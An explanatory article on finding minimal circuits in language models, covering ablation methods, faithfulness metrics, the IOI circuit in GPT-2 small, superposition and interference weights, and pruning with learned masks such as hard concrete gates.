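# Finding minimal circuits in language models with sparse autoencoders and pruning

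## Circuits, ablation and the three things that can be made sparse

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the predictions are good. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out which parts of a network compute what.

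Much of this work involves finding circuits. A circuit is a small piece of a network that can still perform one narrow task after researchers switch off the rest. Circuits are appealing because a person can check a few dozen parts and the connections between them, but no one can read a hundred million weights. It is harder to determine whether those are the parts the model really uses, and the answer depends on what each study means by "part", "switch off" and "perform".

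### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the research on circuits, the list starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token's identity and one for its position. Each later component takes the current list as input and adds its output back to it, so the list at any depth is the sum of those two vectors and the outputs of all earlier components.

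Attention heads move information between token positions. At each position, a head computes three short vectors, a query, a key and a value, whose entries are called channels. The match between the query at one position and the key at an earlier one, measured by their dot product, determines how much weight the earlier position gets. The head averages the values using these weights and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at the query's position. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately and consist of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model considers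 it to be the next token. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP.

### A narrow task

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small usually continues with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose it because a simple rule solves it: give the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. They generated prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The set of prompts on which researchers find and test a circuit is called the circuit's task distribution. Their claims about the circuit apply only to that set unless they also test it on other prompts.

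Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, a difference that makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". It gave the right name the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on IOI, presumably because "Mary" had to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary, not just "John". Most work on IOI uses the logit difference, which is the less strict measure.

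### Nodes, edges and ablation

Researchers define circuits by drawing the model as a graph. A node is one unit that they can keep or remove, and an edge is a connection between two nodes. A circuit is a set of nodes, with the edges between them, proposed as the part of the model that performs a task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use an explicitly operational definition, in which a circuit is a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance. They add that the circuit researchers find depends on how they draw the graph.

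Studies define the nodes of a circuit at very different levels of detail. For Wang and colleagues, a node was an attention head at a particular token position. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used the smallest nodes the architecture allows, which are single neurons, single attention channels, and single entries of the residual stream at the points where a layer reads or writes them. An edge is one nonzero weight. By their count, the simplest possible MLP circuit, one neuron that reads from one entry of the residual stream and writes to one, has three nodes and two edges. A single head of GPT-2 small contains 192 query, key and value channels, so node counts from the two studies are not comparable.

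Ablating a node means switching it off by replacing its activation, the value it outputs on a given input, with another value. A replacement is needed because later parts of the network always receive some number from the node. Researchers use three main replacements.

Zero ablation sets a node's activation to 0, which is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value. A node may output roughly 5 on every prompt, and later components may rely on that constant. Zeroing the node then disrupts those components even if the node carried no information about the task. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy.

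Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of prompts, which removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over IOI sentences with three unrelated names in place of two, one template at a time, so that the grammar stayed the same. A head ablated this way still contributes the information that a name comes next, but not which name. Gao and colleagues instead average over the model's whole training distribution. This leaves much less information about the task in place, so a circuit has to supply more itself to pass their test.

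Resampling, which many papers call activation patching, replaces a node's activation with the one it has on another input, often the same prompt with a crucial word changed. The replacement is a value the node actually takes on some input, but it may carry information about the wrong answer.

Researchers can also ablate an edge instead of a node. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, whereas ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that choices like this can change how faithful the same circuit appears.

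### Sufficiency, necessity and the faithfulness score

A circuit is sufficient if it still performs the task when researchers ablate everything outside it. It is necessary if ablating it alone destroys the model's performance on the task. Neither property implies the other. If a network held two separate copies of the same mechanism, each copy would be sufficient but not necessary.

Sufficiency comes in degrees, and the usual measure is the faithfulness score, the share of the full model's task performance that the circuit recovers alone. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define it as

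$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a measure of performance such as the average logit difference, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit with everything else ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node ablated. Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.2 and the circuit 3.6. The faithfulness score is (3.6 − 0.2) / (4.0 − 0.2) = 3.4 / 3.8, or 0.89.

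The formula subtracts the fully ablated model's score because that model may still score above zero. Mean ablation in particular preserves whatever is constant across the prompts, and the circuit should get no credit for that. Some studies, including the one by Wang and colleagues, instead use the plain ratio of the circuit's score to the model's. In the example this gives 0.90, which is close to the formula's result. But if the fully ablated model scored 2.0, the plain ratio would still be 0.90 while the formula would give 0.80.

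Scores can also go above 1 or below 0, since a circuit can favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, or favour the wrong one. It therefore matters whether the averaging is done before or after dividing. If the full model scores 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit scores 3 and 1.5, dividing the averages gives 0.9, while averaging the two ratios gives 1.125. Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher percentages on the real IOI circuit when they averaged the ratios. Instead of using a share, Gao and colleagues fix a target for the loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) on the task, usually 0.15, and look for the smallest circuit that reaches it.

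The faithfulness score only compares the circuit's outputs with the unpruned model's. A high score alone does not show that the circuit computes the answer the same way the model does, although the word "faithfulness" suggests it.

### The IOI circuit

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for IOI became a model for later work, and Miller and colleagues describe it as the most studied circuit in any language model. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They replaced what one head passes to a chosen later component with its value on a three-name prompt, and kept the heads that mattered to the logit difference. Then they looked for the heads that fed those. They ended with 26 attention heads in seven classes, which account for 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. In the example sentence, some heads detect that the second "John" repeats an earlier token. "S-inhibition"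 heads carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where they alter the queries of the "name mover" heads so that these attend less to "John". The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, now "Mary", into the output. One class of heads pushes against the right answer, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. With all other heads mean-ablated, the circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, a ratio of 87%. The MLP layers were not ablated, so the result concerns only the attention heads.

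When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads took over the copying. They called these heads backup name movers and included them in the circuit. A complete circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, so a circuit without the backup name movers could still be sufficient but would not be complete.

To test for completeness, they remove the same set of nodes from the circuit and from the full model and check whether the two still perform alike. In the network with two copies of one mechanism, suppose the proposed circuit is the first copy. If the researchers remove all of it, the circuit has nothing left, but the full model still works because it has the second copy. The gap in performance shows that the circuit is missing that copy. On the IOI circuit, removing random nodes or whole classes of heads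 produced only small gaps. A greedy search that chose nodes one by one to widen the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The IOI circuit, the best known in the field, is largely sufficient, but this hardest version of the test shows that it is far from complete.

A circuit is minimal if removing any part of it makes it miss its performance target. Wang and colleagues checked a weaker condition, that each node matters once some set of other nodes is removed. Every node passed, though some had an effect of as little as 1% of the original logit difference. In the network with two copies, their condition keeps both, because each copy matters once the other is removed. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit drops one of them, so optimizing for a small circuit works against finding a complete one.

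No search can try every combination of components, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. In practice, "minimal" means the smallest circuit the search found, and its size depends heavily on the faithfulness target. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that a standard model needed 512 edges to reach 70% faithfulness on IOI, 1,000 for 85%, 4,000 for 90% and 16,000 for 95%.

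### Three places to impose sparsity

Neurons make awkward nodes because of superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in activation space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in small networks and found that the overlap causes little error as long as few features are active at once. Under superposition, a single feature involves many neurons, so a circuit made of neurons needs more nodes. Researchers try to get smaller or more readable circuits by making something sparse, meaning mostly zeros, and they usually measure sparsity with L0, the number of nonzero entries.

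One option is to make the activations sparse. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each unit of the dictionary is a latent, and whatever the sum fails to reproduce is the error term. The model's weights don't change, but the candidate nodes are now latents, each meant to represent one feature. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, Marks and colleagues recovered most of the performance on choosing the right verb form with fewer than 100 nodes, while circuits of neurons needed around 1,500 to recover half. They acknowledge that this comparison somewhat favors the latents, because the latent circuits also include error terms, and a single error term is a whole vector containing everything the dictionary missed.

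Making a model's weights sparse reduces the number of connections in it. Gao and colleagues train transformers from scratch while holding most weights at zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has few enough inputs and outputs for a person to trace, and the model is less able to spread one concept over many neurons. Their circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on the training distribution. However, this method produces a new model instead of explaining an existing one, and it requires 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of similar ability.

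The remaining option is to make the circuit sparse by keeping only a few of the model's parts. Researchers do this with a mask, a list that assigns a one or a zero to each node or edge, and they ablate those assigned a zero. An optimiser learns a separate mask for each task by trading task performance against the number of parts kept. The mask is meant to isolate the parts the task needs, but it doesn't make them easier to understand. In a dense model, the neurons or heads that remain are as tangled as they were before.

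Studies therefore combine these kinds of sparsity. Marks and colleagues select sparse autoencoder latents by estimating each latent's effect on the output and keeping those above a threshold, without learning a mask. Gao and colleagues use all three kinds. They make the weights sparse, let only one in four activations be nonzero at each node location, and learn a separate mask for each of 20 small tasks in Python code, such as predicting whether a string should close with a single or double quotation mark.

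## Why superposition makes circuits large

Most features are rare, so a network that gave every feature its own neuron would leave most of its neurons idle most of the time. Elhage and colleagues give the example of references to Martin Luther King, which few tokens contain. Two features that rarely occur together can share neurons and seldom interfere with each other. Many features can share neurons this way. A space with n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

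Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two numbers and reconstruct all five. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more than two features required a ReLU at the output, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A purely linear network never stores more features than it has dimensions.

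### Three features in two neurons

For three equally common and equally important features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. Each feature gets a direction of length 1, at 120 degrees to the other two:

$$f_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad f_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad f_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The first number in each pair is the activation of neuron 1 when that feature is active, and the second is the activation of neuron 2. A feature's readout is the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction. When only feature 1 is active, the activations are (1, 0), so the readout for feature 1 is 1. The readout for feature 2 should be 0, but it is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, an error called interference.

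| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ReLU turns every −0.5 into 0, so recovery is perfect as long as only one feature is active. With two active, each of their readouts drops to 0.5. With all three active, the activations cancel, and the result looks the same as when no feature is active.

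Suppose the task is to tell feature 1 from feature 2, and every prompt contains exactly one of them. Neuron 1 outputs 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for feature 2, so its sign gives the answer even when neuron 2 is ablated. Neuron 1 alone is therefore a sufficient circuit. But it isn't specific to feature 1, because it also responds to feature 3, with the same −0.5 as for feature 2. The circuit works because feature 3 never occurs in the task distribution. Neuron 2 alone is also sufficient, since it outputs 0 for feature 1 and 0.87 for feature 2, so even this small network has two one-node circuits for the task.

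A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotating the feature directions has the same effect. For example, two features with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are at right angles, so they don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both features. Whether the cause is superposition or rotation, one feature takes up several nodes in a circuit of neurons.

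In a wider layer, the number of neurons a circuit needs depends on how much other active features interfere. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and every feature's direction has entries of equal size (about 0.03) with random signs. Each neuron then supplies a thousandth of a feature's readout. If pruning leaves 100 neurons, the readout of an active feature falls from 1 to 0.1, while each other active feature typically adds or subtracts about 0.01. The remaining neurons can easily distinguish one feature from one alternative. But if 100 other features are active, their interference adds up to about 0.1, which is as large as the signal. In the full layer, it would be about 0.3 against a signal of 1. A narrow task on uniform prompts can therefore have a small circuit even when the feature it depends on is spread across the whole layer.

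### Computing in superposition

Networks also have to combine features, for instance to detect that a text is both in French and about law. One neuron can compute this logical AND of two features as ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 if a and b are both 1, and 0 otherwise. But with one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons to cover every pair. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that a single layer can represent all the pairs with far fewer.

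In their construction, each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so its output is positive only when at least two of those features are active. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both A and B shows whether both features are active. If they are, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If A is active but B is not, a neuron's output is positive only when its subset includes another active feature. This is uncommon when few features are active, and averaging reduces the error when it does happen. For a fixed error and a fixed number of active features, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features.

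The construction also works when the inputs are in superposition, though it then needs more neurons. Hänni and colleagues extended it to deep networks by adding layers that clean up accumulated interference. In these networks, layers of width d can emulate a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network able to compute every task needs more width than a layer that only stores the results.

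Such a layer uses a group of neurons, rather than a single one, to compute each AND, such as "A and B". A neuron that reads 30 features takes part in 435 ANDs, one for each pair. Pruning may still keep only one neuron from the group for "A and B" if the task's prompts never activate the other 28 features that neuron reads. The resulting circuit is sufficient on those prompts, but on other text it would mistake other pairs of features for A and B.

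Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already represents all the pairwise ANDs. A researcher may therefore be able to read a concept from a layer's activations even if no later part of the model uses it. So a node that carries information about a task doesn't necessarily belong in the task's circuit.

These proofs show what networks can do, but there is little evidence that trained language models do it. If a model corrects accumulated interference, small changes to its activations should barely affect its output. Heimersheim and Mendel found this pattern in GPT-2 small, and Hänni and colleagues call it weak evidence of error correction. Their theory covers only features that are either present or absent, and it assumes that few are active at once. It describes how the number of neurons grows, but not how many a layer of realistic size would need.

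### Interference weights

Overlapping directions also create connections between features that have nothing to do with each other. The triangle network can be seen as a circuit for copying, with three features going in and the same three coming out. The dot products of the directions give the effective weight from each input feature to each output feature:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

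Copying needs only the three weights of 1. The six weights of −0.5 exist because three directions don't fit at right angles in two dimensions. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such connections interference weights and defines them in two ways. The first definition compares each weight with the weight the network would have if its features didn't have to share dimensions. By this definition, all six −0.5 weights are interference. By the second, a weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. Removing a −0.5 weight from the triangle network changes nothing when one feature is active, because the ReLU zeroes the negative value it produces. When two features are active, removing the weight improves the reconstruction, because the −0.5 weights pull their readouts down to 0.5.

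Discarding small weights may not separate real weights from interference, because the two can overlap in size. Olah and colleagues first trained a toy network to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions. The real weights were clearly positive and similar across two training runs with different random seeds, while the interference weights differed between runs. The researchers then trained a network to reproduce a more complicated pattern of connections, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, and found that real and interference weights overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues describe these results as preliminary and ask readers to treat them with low confidence.

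A year later, Turner, Wu and Batson measured interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026). They replaced its MLP neurons with the 4,096 latents of a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. They then calculated the 331 million effective weights among tokens, positions, latents and logits. There are so many because each connection now has its own weight, whereas in the original model all the connections share the 256 entries of the residual stream.

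After the token "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Training would be very unlikely to have produced it if each weight could change independently of the others. The weight connects one token directly to another, so a badly trained transcoder can't have caused it.

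### What happens when a dense model is pruned

The same example shows why it is hard to cut a dense model down to a few parts. Information reaches the model's output by three routes: directly from the current token, through attention, and through the MLP. Each route gives its highest score to a different wrong token (" Mrs", "ely" and "ATION" respectively). The model predicts "E" because it is the only token that all three score fairly highly. A circuit for this prediction therefore needs contributions from several routes, if only to offset one another's errors.

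Some nodes may stay in a circuit only because they cancel other contributions. Turner and colleagues examined a latent that is active on newlines in code. Information about a token's position reaches it both directly and through attention, and these two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant value. If pruning removed only one of them, the latent would start to vary with position, so the circuit has to keep both or neither. A method that scores parts one at a time would rate each as important, even though their combined effect is almost zero.

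Interference can also be helpful. In real text, many features occur together, whereas *Toy Models of Superposition* mostly treats them as independent. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes an autoencoder trained to compress lists of the words present in passages of internet text. It learned overlapping directions for features that tended to occur together, so interference between them strengthened the right readouts. A node in such a model can help with a task through features that someone studying the task would not think to look for.

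Turner and colleagues also tested how many weights they could prune while keeping the whole model working. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Performance was much worse with only 1% left, about as many weights as the original model has parameters. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights lowered the loss on average. The benefits were uneven, and they estimate that 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total benefit and 13.6% would preserve 99%. Even 2.4% is about 8 million weights for a one-layer model. A circuit for a single task can be far smaller, but these figures suggest that interference accounts for only part of the density.

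### Is a dense model a compressed sparse one?

Elhage and colleagues proposed that trained networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". In the imagined larger network, every feature has its own neuron and connects to only a few others, so the circuit for a narrow task is small. The real model squeezes this network into fewer dimensions. On this view, circuits in dense models are large because researchers look for them among the real model's neurons, and they would be small if researchers used units that matched individual features.

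Several findings fit the hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues showed that small trained networks can compute absolute values in superposition, and Hänni and colleagues proved that much more complicated computations are possible. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is the kind of flaw that compression would produce. Gao and colleagues found smaller circuits in weight-sparse models, which also fits, but because those are different networks, the result shows only that sparse solutions exist, not that dense models contain them.

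The tiny transformer is a more direct test, and its result is mixed. If the hypothesis holds and the transcoder has found the right features, removing interference should leave a sparse network, but the network that remained was still dense. Turner and colleagues suspect they used the wrong units. Some of the transcoder's latents still respond to several unrelated things, and the model may work with groups of tokens, such as parts of speech, while their analysis treats each token separately. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any failure to find a sparse network can be blamed on the choice of units.

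The larger network might be hard to reconstruct even with the right features. Olah and colleagues give the example of two features that must both be doubled. If a model stores them as opposite directions in one dimension, a single weight of 2 doubles both. The larger network would have two weights, one for each feature, and the small model's weight is not their sum. Methods that rely on the small model's weights being sums of the larger network's weights would fail here.

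In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) question whether directions in activation space are the right thing to look for. They argue that analysing one layer's activations in isolation tends to find "features of the activations", which describe statistical patterns in the data, instead of the features the model computes with. For example, a layer might represent red or blue squares and circles. The model could use separate features for colour and shape, with two active for each object, or one feature for each of the four combinations. A sparse autoencoder that minimizes the number of active latents would favour the combinations in either case. The activations alone can't show which features the model uses, because that depends on how later layers process them.

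Transcoders predict a layer's output from its input, so they use more of the model's structure, but they don't fully avoid the problem. A commenter on the post described an MLP that rotates a two-dimensional space in which the data lie on a curve. A transcoder would divide the curve into many features, even though the MLP applies the same rotation to every point. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that standard transcoders have this weakness.

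They also conceded that they have no conclusive argument. Critics replied that knowing a model represents red squares is useful even if it handles colour and shape separately, and that researchers can change a feature and see whether the output responds as expected. Such interventions would reveal features that don't affect the output. But as Chughtai and Bushnaq pointed out, they are worse at distinguishing a feature the model uses from a direction close to it, because changing either would have much the same effect. A circuit built from these nearby directions could pass a test of sufficiency and still misdescribe the computation.

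## How a learned mask prunes a model down to a circuit

To find a circuit with a mask, researchers freeze the model's weights and attach a gate to each node. A node with activation $a_i$ and gate $z_i$ then outputs

$$z_i\, a_i + (1 - z_i)\, \tilde{a}_i$$

where $\tilde{a}_i$ is the ablation value, the number that replaces the node's activation. A gate of 1 leaves the node as it was, and a gate of 0 ablates it. An optimiser looks for the gates that minimise

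$$L_{\text{task}}(z) + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the average loss on the task's prompts with the gates in place. The second is the number of nodes kept, multiplied by λ, the penalty per node. Gates on edges work the same way.

Studies define the task loss differently. Gao and colleagues penalize wrong answers. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, penalize differences between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. A circuit trained this way has to reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, object that a KL divergence over the whole vocabulary also penalizes a circuit for losing abilities unrelated to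 the task.

### The price of a node

Suppose a model contains a 12-node circuit with a loss of 0.14 and a 40-node circuit with a loss of 0.05. Which one minimises the objective depends on λ:

| λ | 12 nodes | 40 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.141 | 0.054 |
| 0.0032 | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.45 |

The larger circuit has 28 more nodes than the smaller one and lowers the loss by 0.09, or about 0.0032 per extra node. Its loss plus node penalty is therefore lower than the smaller circuit's only when the penalty per node is below about 0.0032.

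Some circuits are never selected, whatever the value of λ. For example, a 25-node circuit with a loss of 0.10 would beat the 40-node circuit only if λ were above 0.0033, and the 12-node circuit only if λ were below 0.0031. No λ meets both conditions, yet a researcher who wanted the smallest circuit with a loss under 0.12 would need this one. It therefore helps to set a target for the loss or the size directly, as Gao and colleagues and Bhaskar and colleagues do.

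### Gates that gradient descent can train

Gradient descent adjusts a parameter according to how the loss changes when that parameter moves slightly. Suppose a gate is open when its parameter is above 0 and closed otherwise. Moving the parameter from 0.30 to 0.31 leaves the gate open and the loss unchanged, so the slope is zero. The slope is also zero everywhere else except at the threshold, where it is undefined.

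Letting gates take any value between 0 and 1 avoids this problem, but rounding them at the end can break the circuit. A gate of 0.3 passes on 30% of a node's signal, and a circuit that works with 30% may fail with 0% or 100%. Penalizing the sum of the gates also tends to lower every gate a little instead of closing some completely.

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, solved the problem by making the gates random. They wanted to prune weights while training a network, but the same gates work on a frozen one. Each of these "hard concrete" gates has a parameter θ. At every training step, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

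$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \theta}{\beta}\right), \qquad z = \min(1,\ \max(0,\ 1.2\,s - 0.1))$$

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β determines how strongly the values cluster at the ends. The second formula stretches the range to between −0.1 and 1.1, then sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so many gates are exactly 0 or 1. With θ = 0 and β = 0.5, draws of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 give gates of 0, 0.73 and 1. Over many draws, the gate is fully closed 23% of the time, fully open 23% of the time, and otherwise in between. At θ = 2, it is fully open 69% of the time and fully closed 4% of the time. At θ = −2, it is fully open 4% of the time and fully closed 69% of the time.

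A small increase in θ makes the node slightly more active on average, so the average loss has a usable slope. The size penalty becomes the expected number of nonzero gates. Each gate has probability σ(θ + 2.4β) of being nonzero, which also has a slope. Because the penalty depends on whether a gate is closed, not how far it is open, it doesn't reward turning all the gates down. After training, researchers drop the randomness and use a threshold to set each gate to 0 or 1, as *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes.

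Continuous sparsification uses no randomness. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) sets each gate to σ(βs), where s is the trained parameter and β grows during training. As β increases from 1 to 10, a gate with s = 0.5 rises from 0.62 to 0.993, and one with s = −0.5 falls from 0.38 to 0.007. The sigmoid gradually turns into a step, so rounding the gates to 0 or 1 at the end changes them very little. The drawback is that the slope away from the threshold disappears as the step sharpens, so a gate that ends up on the wrong side early on is hard to bring back.

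Gao and colleagues use an exact step function from the start, so every gate is 0 or 1 when the model computes its output. To compute gradients, the optimiser replaces the step's slope with that of a sigmoid. This surrogate gradient is biased because it describes a smoother function than the one the model ran. But the loss is always the loss of a real circuit, with no half-open gates. A closed gate also still receives a gradient, so a node can return to the circuit if later removals make it useful. They also tried pruning with hard concrete gates and could not match their own method. That result comes from one group's models, and hard concrete gates remain common elsewhere.

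### From a trained mask to a circuit of a given loss

In the full algorithm of Gao and colleagues, each neuron, attention channel and residual-stream read or write gets one gate. The gate has the same value on every prompt and at every token position, so the search can't keep a node at one token and drop it at the next.

Each gate's parameter starts at a random value drawn from a distribution with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so practically every node starts inside the circuit. After each training step, the method clamps the parameters to the range from −1 to 1, which keeps every gate close enough to the threshold to cross it. The initial λ is 0.0001, and each training batch contains 64 pairs of prompts.

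Training rarely leaves the desired number of gates open. Gao and colleagues therefore use bisection to find the size k at which the circuit just meets the loss target, presumably ranking nodes by their parameters and keeping the top k. For example, if 400 nodes meet the target, they try 200, and if 200 fail, they try 300. The final k sometimes differs a lot from the number of gates open at the end of training.

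Pruned models are often badly calibrated, so their probabilities can be too extreme or not extreme enough even when the right answer gets the highest one. To correct this, Gao and colleagues fit a scale and a shift to the final logits. Suppose that, on every prompt with two possible answers, a circuit gives the right answer a logit 1 higher than the wrong answer's. Its loss is log(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.31, well above the usual target of 0.15. Doubling the logits lowers the loss to log(1 + e⁻²) = 0.13, so the circuit meets the target without any extra nodes. Meeting the target therefore shows that a circuit can tell the answers apart, but not that it is as confident as the unpruned model. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this rescaling and shifting is principled in general.

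The results depend heavily on λ, the learning rate and other settings. For each combination of model and task, an automatic tuner does 256 pruning runs, in 32 rounds of eight. Gao and colleagues report that the first rounds generally give poor circuits and that the results improve dramatically towards the end. A circuit's size therefore partly reflects how much effort went into the search. Even after tuning, some nodes with almost no effect remained, and the researchers removed them by hand from the circuits they studied closely.

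### Scoring parts one at a time

Some methods avoid training a mask by measuring how much each part matters. The direct way is to ablate one node, record the change in performance, restore the node and move on to the next. This takes a separate run for every node. Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once from slopes:

$$\text{estimated change} = (\tilde{a}_i - a_i)\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

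where m is the measure of performance. If a node's activation is 5, its ablation value is 3 and the logit difference rises by 0.1 for each unit of activation, the estimate is −0.2. One forward and one backward pass supply the slopes for every node. Edge attribution patching applies the same idea to edges and keeps the highest-ranked ones.

ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, removes edges one at a time, starting at the last layer and working backwards. If removing an edge changes the output by less than a threshold, ACDC leaves it out while testing the others. The number of steps grows with the number of edges, which is a problem for large models.

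These methods differ in how they handle redundancy. Suppose nodes A and B each carry the same signal with a strength of 1, and a later component passes on their sum, capped at 1. Without the signal, the model can only guess between two answers.

| Kept | Task loss | Objective at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| A only | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| B only | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Neither | 0.69 | 0.69 |

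Ablating either A or B alone changes nothing, because the other still supplies the signal, so both nodes get a score of zero. Attribution patching also gives zero for both, because their sum is 2, which is above the cap, so small changes to it have no effect. A method that ranks nodes by these scores discards both copies, and the circuit fails. ACDC would remove whichever copy it tested first and then keep the other.

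A learned mask also keeps one copy, but the task doesn't determine which. Suppose the mask uses the step function of Gao and colleagues, and the parameters for A and B start at 0.095 and 0.108. While both gates are open, only the size penalty affects the parameters, so both fall. A's parameter crosses zero first and its gate closes. From then on, the task loss keeps B's gate open. If the random starting values had been swapped, the circuit would have contained A.

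Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits at every loss target by learning a mask than by selecting the nodes with the highest attribution scores.

### Masks over neurons and weights

*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) used learned masks to test what grammatical information is encoded in BERT, an early language model from Google. The usual method was to train a small network, called a probe, to predict a property such as part of speech from BERT's activations. But a powerful probe can learn the task by itself, so its success is weak evidence that BERT encodes the property. Cao and colleagues instead froze BERT's main layers and trained hard concrete gates that could only remove parts of them, along with a simple output layer for each task. They kept λ at zero for the first quarter of training, raised it steadily over the next half and then held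 it fixed, so that training could find a working network before shrinking it.

To check how much the masks learned by themselves, they also tested masks on models with randomly reset weights. On dependency parsing (working out which words in a sentence depend on which), a mask over neurons scored 86.9 on BERT. It scored 54.3 when they reset the main layers but kept the learned word vectors, and 39.8 when they reset everything. Ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the weights, still reached 74.5 on the fully reset model. So masks are much less able than fine-tuning to create an ability the model lacks.

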